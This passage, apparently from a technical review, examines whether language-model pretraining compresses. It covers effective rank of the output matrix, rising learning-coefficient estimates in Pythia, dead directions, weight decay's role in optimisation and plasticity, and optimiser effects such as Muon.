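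The result does not contradict the theory of low-rank products, because the output matrix is not part of a purely linear pair. Frequent tokens dominate the gradient and keep pushing the matrix in similar directions. Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that with little weight decay, these directions keep growing. That would lower the effective rank, as it did in Mehendale and Chopra's single-hidden-layer network.

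Larger batches also gave a higher effective rank, probably because averaging over more text makes common tokens less dominant. The effect was small in the larger models, so it may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that low rank in the output matrix was a poor predictor of performance. Models with 4 million parameters and similar losses had effective ranks from about 10 to 80 per cent of the maximum. The smallest models performed best with weak decay, despite its effect on rank.

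They also looked at saturation, in which some small Pythia models get worse near the end of training. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose as the effective rank of the output matrix dropped sharply. An OLMo-style model with the same settings, but with its attention and feed-forward layers applied in sequence instead of in parallel, showed neither change. Another version, trained on fewer tokens with smaller batches, gradually lost much of its rank but did not get worse. During a single pass, rank can fall with or without the model getting worse, or it may not fall sharply at all, and none of these models moved to a simpler solution that generalises better as its rank fell.

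Here too, activations and weights behaved differently. The effective rank of the final activations hardly changed across training settings that greatly altered the output matrix, so the contraction that Li and colleagues found cannot substitute for a measurement of the weights.

### The learning coefficient rises

Shirodkar's compression phase concerns degeneracy, which the learning coefficient c measures more directly than rank does. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated c by sampling at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared these estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5.

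The two measures are related through volume. Suppose a model has d weights and we round each one to a grid with spacing h. Each grid cell has a volume proportional to h^d, while the region where the loss rises by less than ε has a volume of roughly ε^c. For a cell to fit inside the region, each weight needs about

(c/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. With a million weights, c = 100,000 and ε = 1/1,024, that is one bit per weight. If c doubles, each weight needs two bits. The argument compares only volumes, so a cell of the right volume could still have the wrong shape to fit. Urdshals and colleagues present it as an informal link between the theory and practical compression.

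In every model plotted, the estimated c rose during training, and the models needed finer rounding. The relation between the two was close to linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. The models were becoming less degenerate and harder to compress, as expected during accumulation. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 43 per parameter for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and far more for the smaller ones, so the rise in c extends beyond compute-optimal training.

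These estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and nobody knows the true c of a large transformer. The estimator also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, which is doubtful midway through pretraining. Rounding is a useful check because it involves no sampling, and it supports the same conclusion.

Pythia is also one of the families in which Li and colleagues found a late contraction of activations, so its representations can become more concentrated while its weights encode a more complex solution. A model can also have weights of low effective rank and still compress poorly. Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' smallest models, trained with weak decay, performed well despite an output matrix of very low effective rank, but performed much worse after rounding.

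The claim holds if "stays in accumulation" means that the network as a whole does not enter a sustained phase of falling complexity, but it is not true of every part of the network or every moment of training. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, for example, the estimated c fell during some stages. The evidence also comes mainly from models that were trained with ordinary levels of weight decay and are far smaller than the largest in use.

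A more direct test would look for dead directions. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes one kind, a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed. Counting such units at successive checkpoints would show whether pretraining creates them. The search has to exclude directions that the architecture makes dead from the start. LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, subtracts the mean of its inputs, so its output never varies along one direction that depends only on the layer's learnt scales. Shirodkar found this direction almost exactly where predicted in trained models with LayerNorm, but not in models with RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

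A falling weight norm would not establish that pretraining has reached the compression phase either. In layers followed by normalisation, cutting the learning rate η to a tenth under plain SGD lowers by 44 per cent the norm at which growth and decay balance, even if the solution becomes no simpler.

### Decay as an aid to optimisation

If pretraining does not usually compress, weight decay must be useful for some other reason. D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay mainly helps optimisation in language-model training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* summarises this line of work as finding that, in single-pass training, decay matters more for stability and convergence than for generalisation. Decay limits the size of the weights, which keeps the effective learning rate from falling too far, so later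 text can still change the model.

Kobayashi and colleagues' perplexities fit this account, because decay in the feed-forward layers, where the nuclear-norm theorem does not apply, improved performance more than decay in attention did. Kulkarni and colleagues cite the same control of the effective learning rate to explain why decay preserves rank in the output matrix. But decay also narrows the gap between training and held-out loss, which shows that it regularises to some extent.

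Both roles may contribute to plasticity, which is how well a model learns from further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. The table gives the best λ at each stage.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
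| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model that learnt best after pretraining did not have the lowest pretraining loss. Lower rank in the query–key product could be one reason, because it might stop a model from fitting noise in the pretraining text. But stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made it easier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from the activations with a linear classifier. The experiments changed all three together, so the role of rank remains a conjecture.

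### Muon and repeated text

The choice of optimiser could affect whether a single-pass run compresses. Muon, which gives every direction of the gradient equal strength, tends to keep effective rank high. But Shirodkar reports that an optimiser of this kind forms clean dead directions, while a standard optimiser can leave a deep network's dead structure too diffuse to measure. These findings may be compatible, since a network could spread its learning over many directions and still shut down the few it does not need.

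In a simple calculation for a product of two factors with no weight decay, gradient descent shrinks an unsupported singular value σ at the rate 2σ². Shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as long as shrinking it from 1 to 0.1. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) derives the same kind of slowdown for Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales each gradient using a running record of earlier ones. Under Muon without noise, the rate is proportional to √σ, so σ reaches zero in a finite time. But in real training, Muon amplifies noise in weak directions, which could stop their singular values from reaching zero. Neither effect's size has been measured in a long pretraining run, and Shirodkar notes that his decay rates have not been derived for Muon.

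Repeating the training text is a more direct way to find out what prevents compression. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that larger weight decay improves the pretraining loss when a model makes several passes through its data. We would expect this if repetition creates memorised structure that decay can remove, but a lower loss does not show that rank or c has fallen.

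To separate the effect of training time from that of new data, one could train two language models for the same number of steps with the same η and λ, one on new text throughout and the other on a small collection repeated many times. If the learning coefficient eventually fell only in the second model, the steady supply of new text would be keeping ordinary pretraining in the accumulation phase. If it fell in both after enough decay times, ordinary runs would be ending too soon to reach the compression phase.
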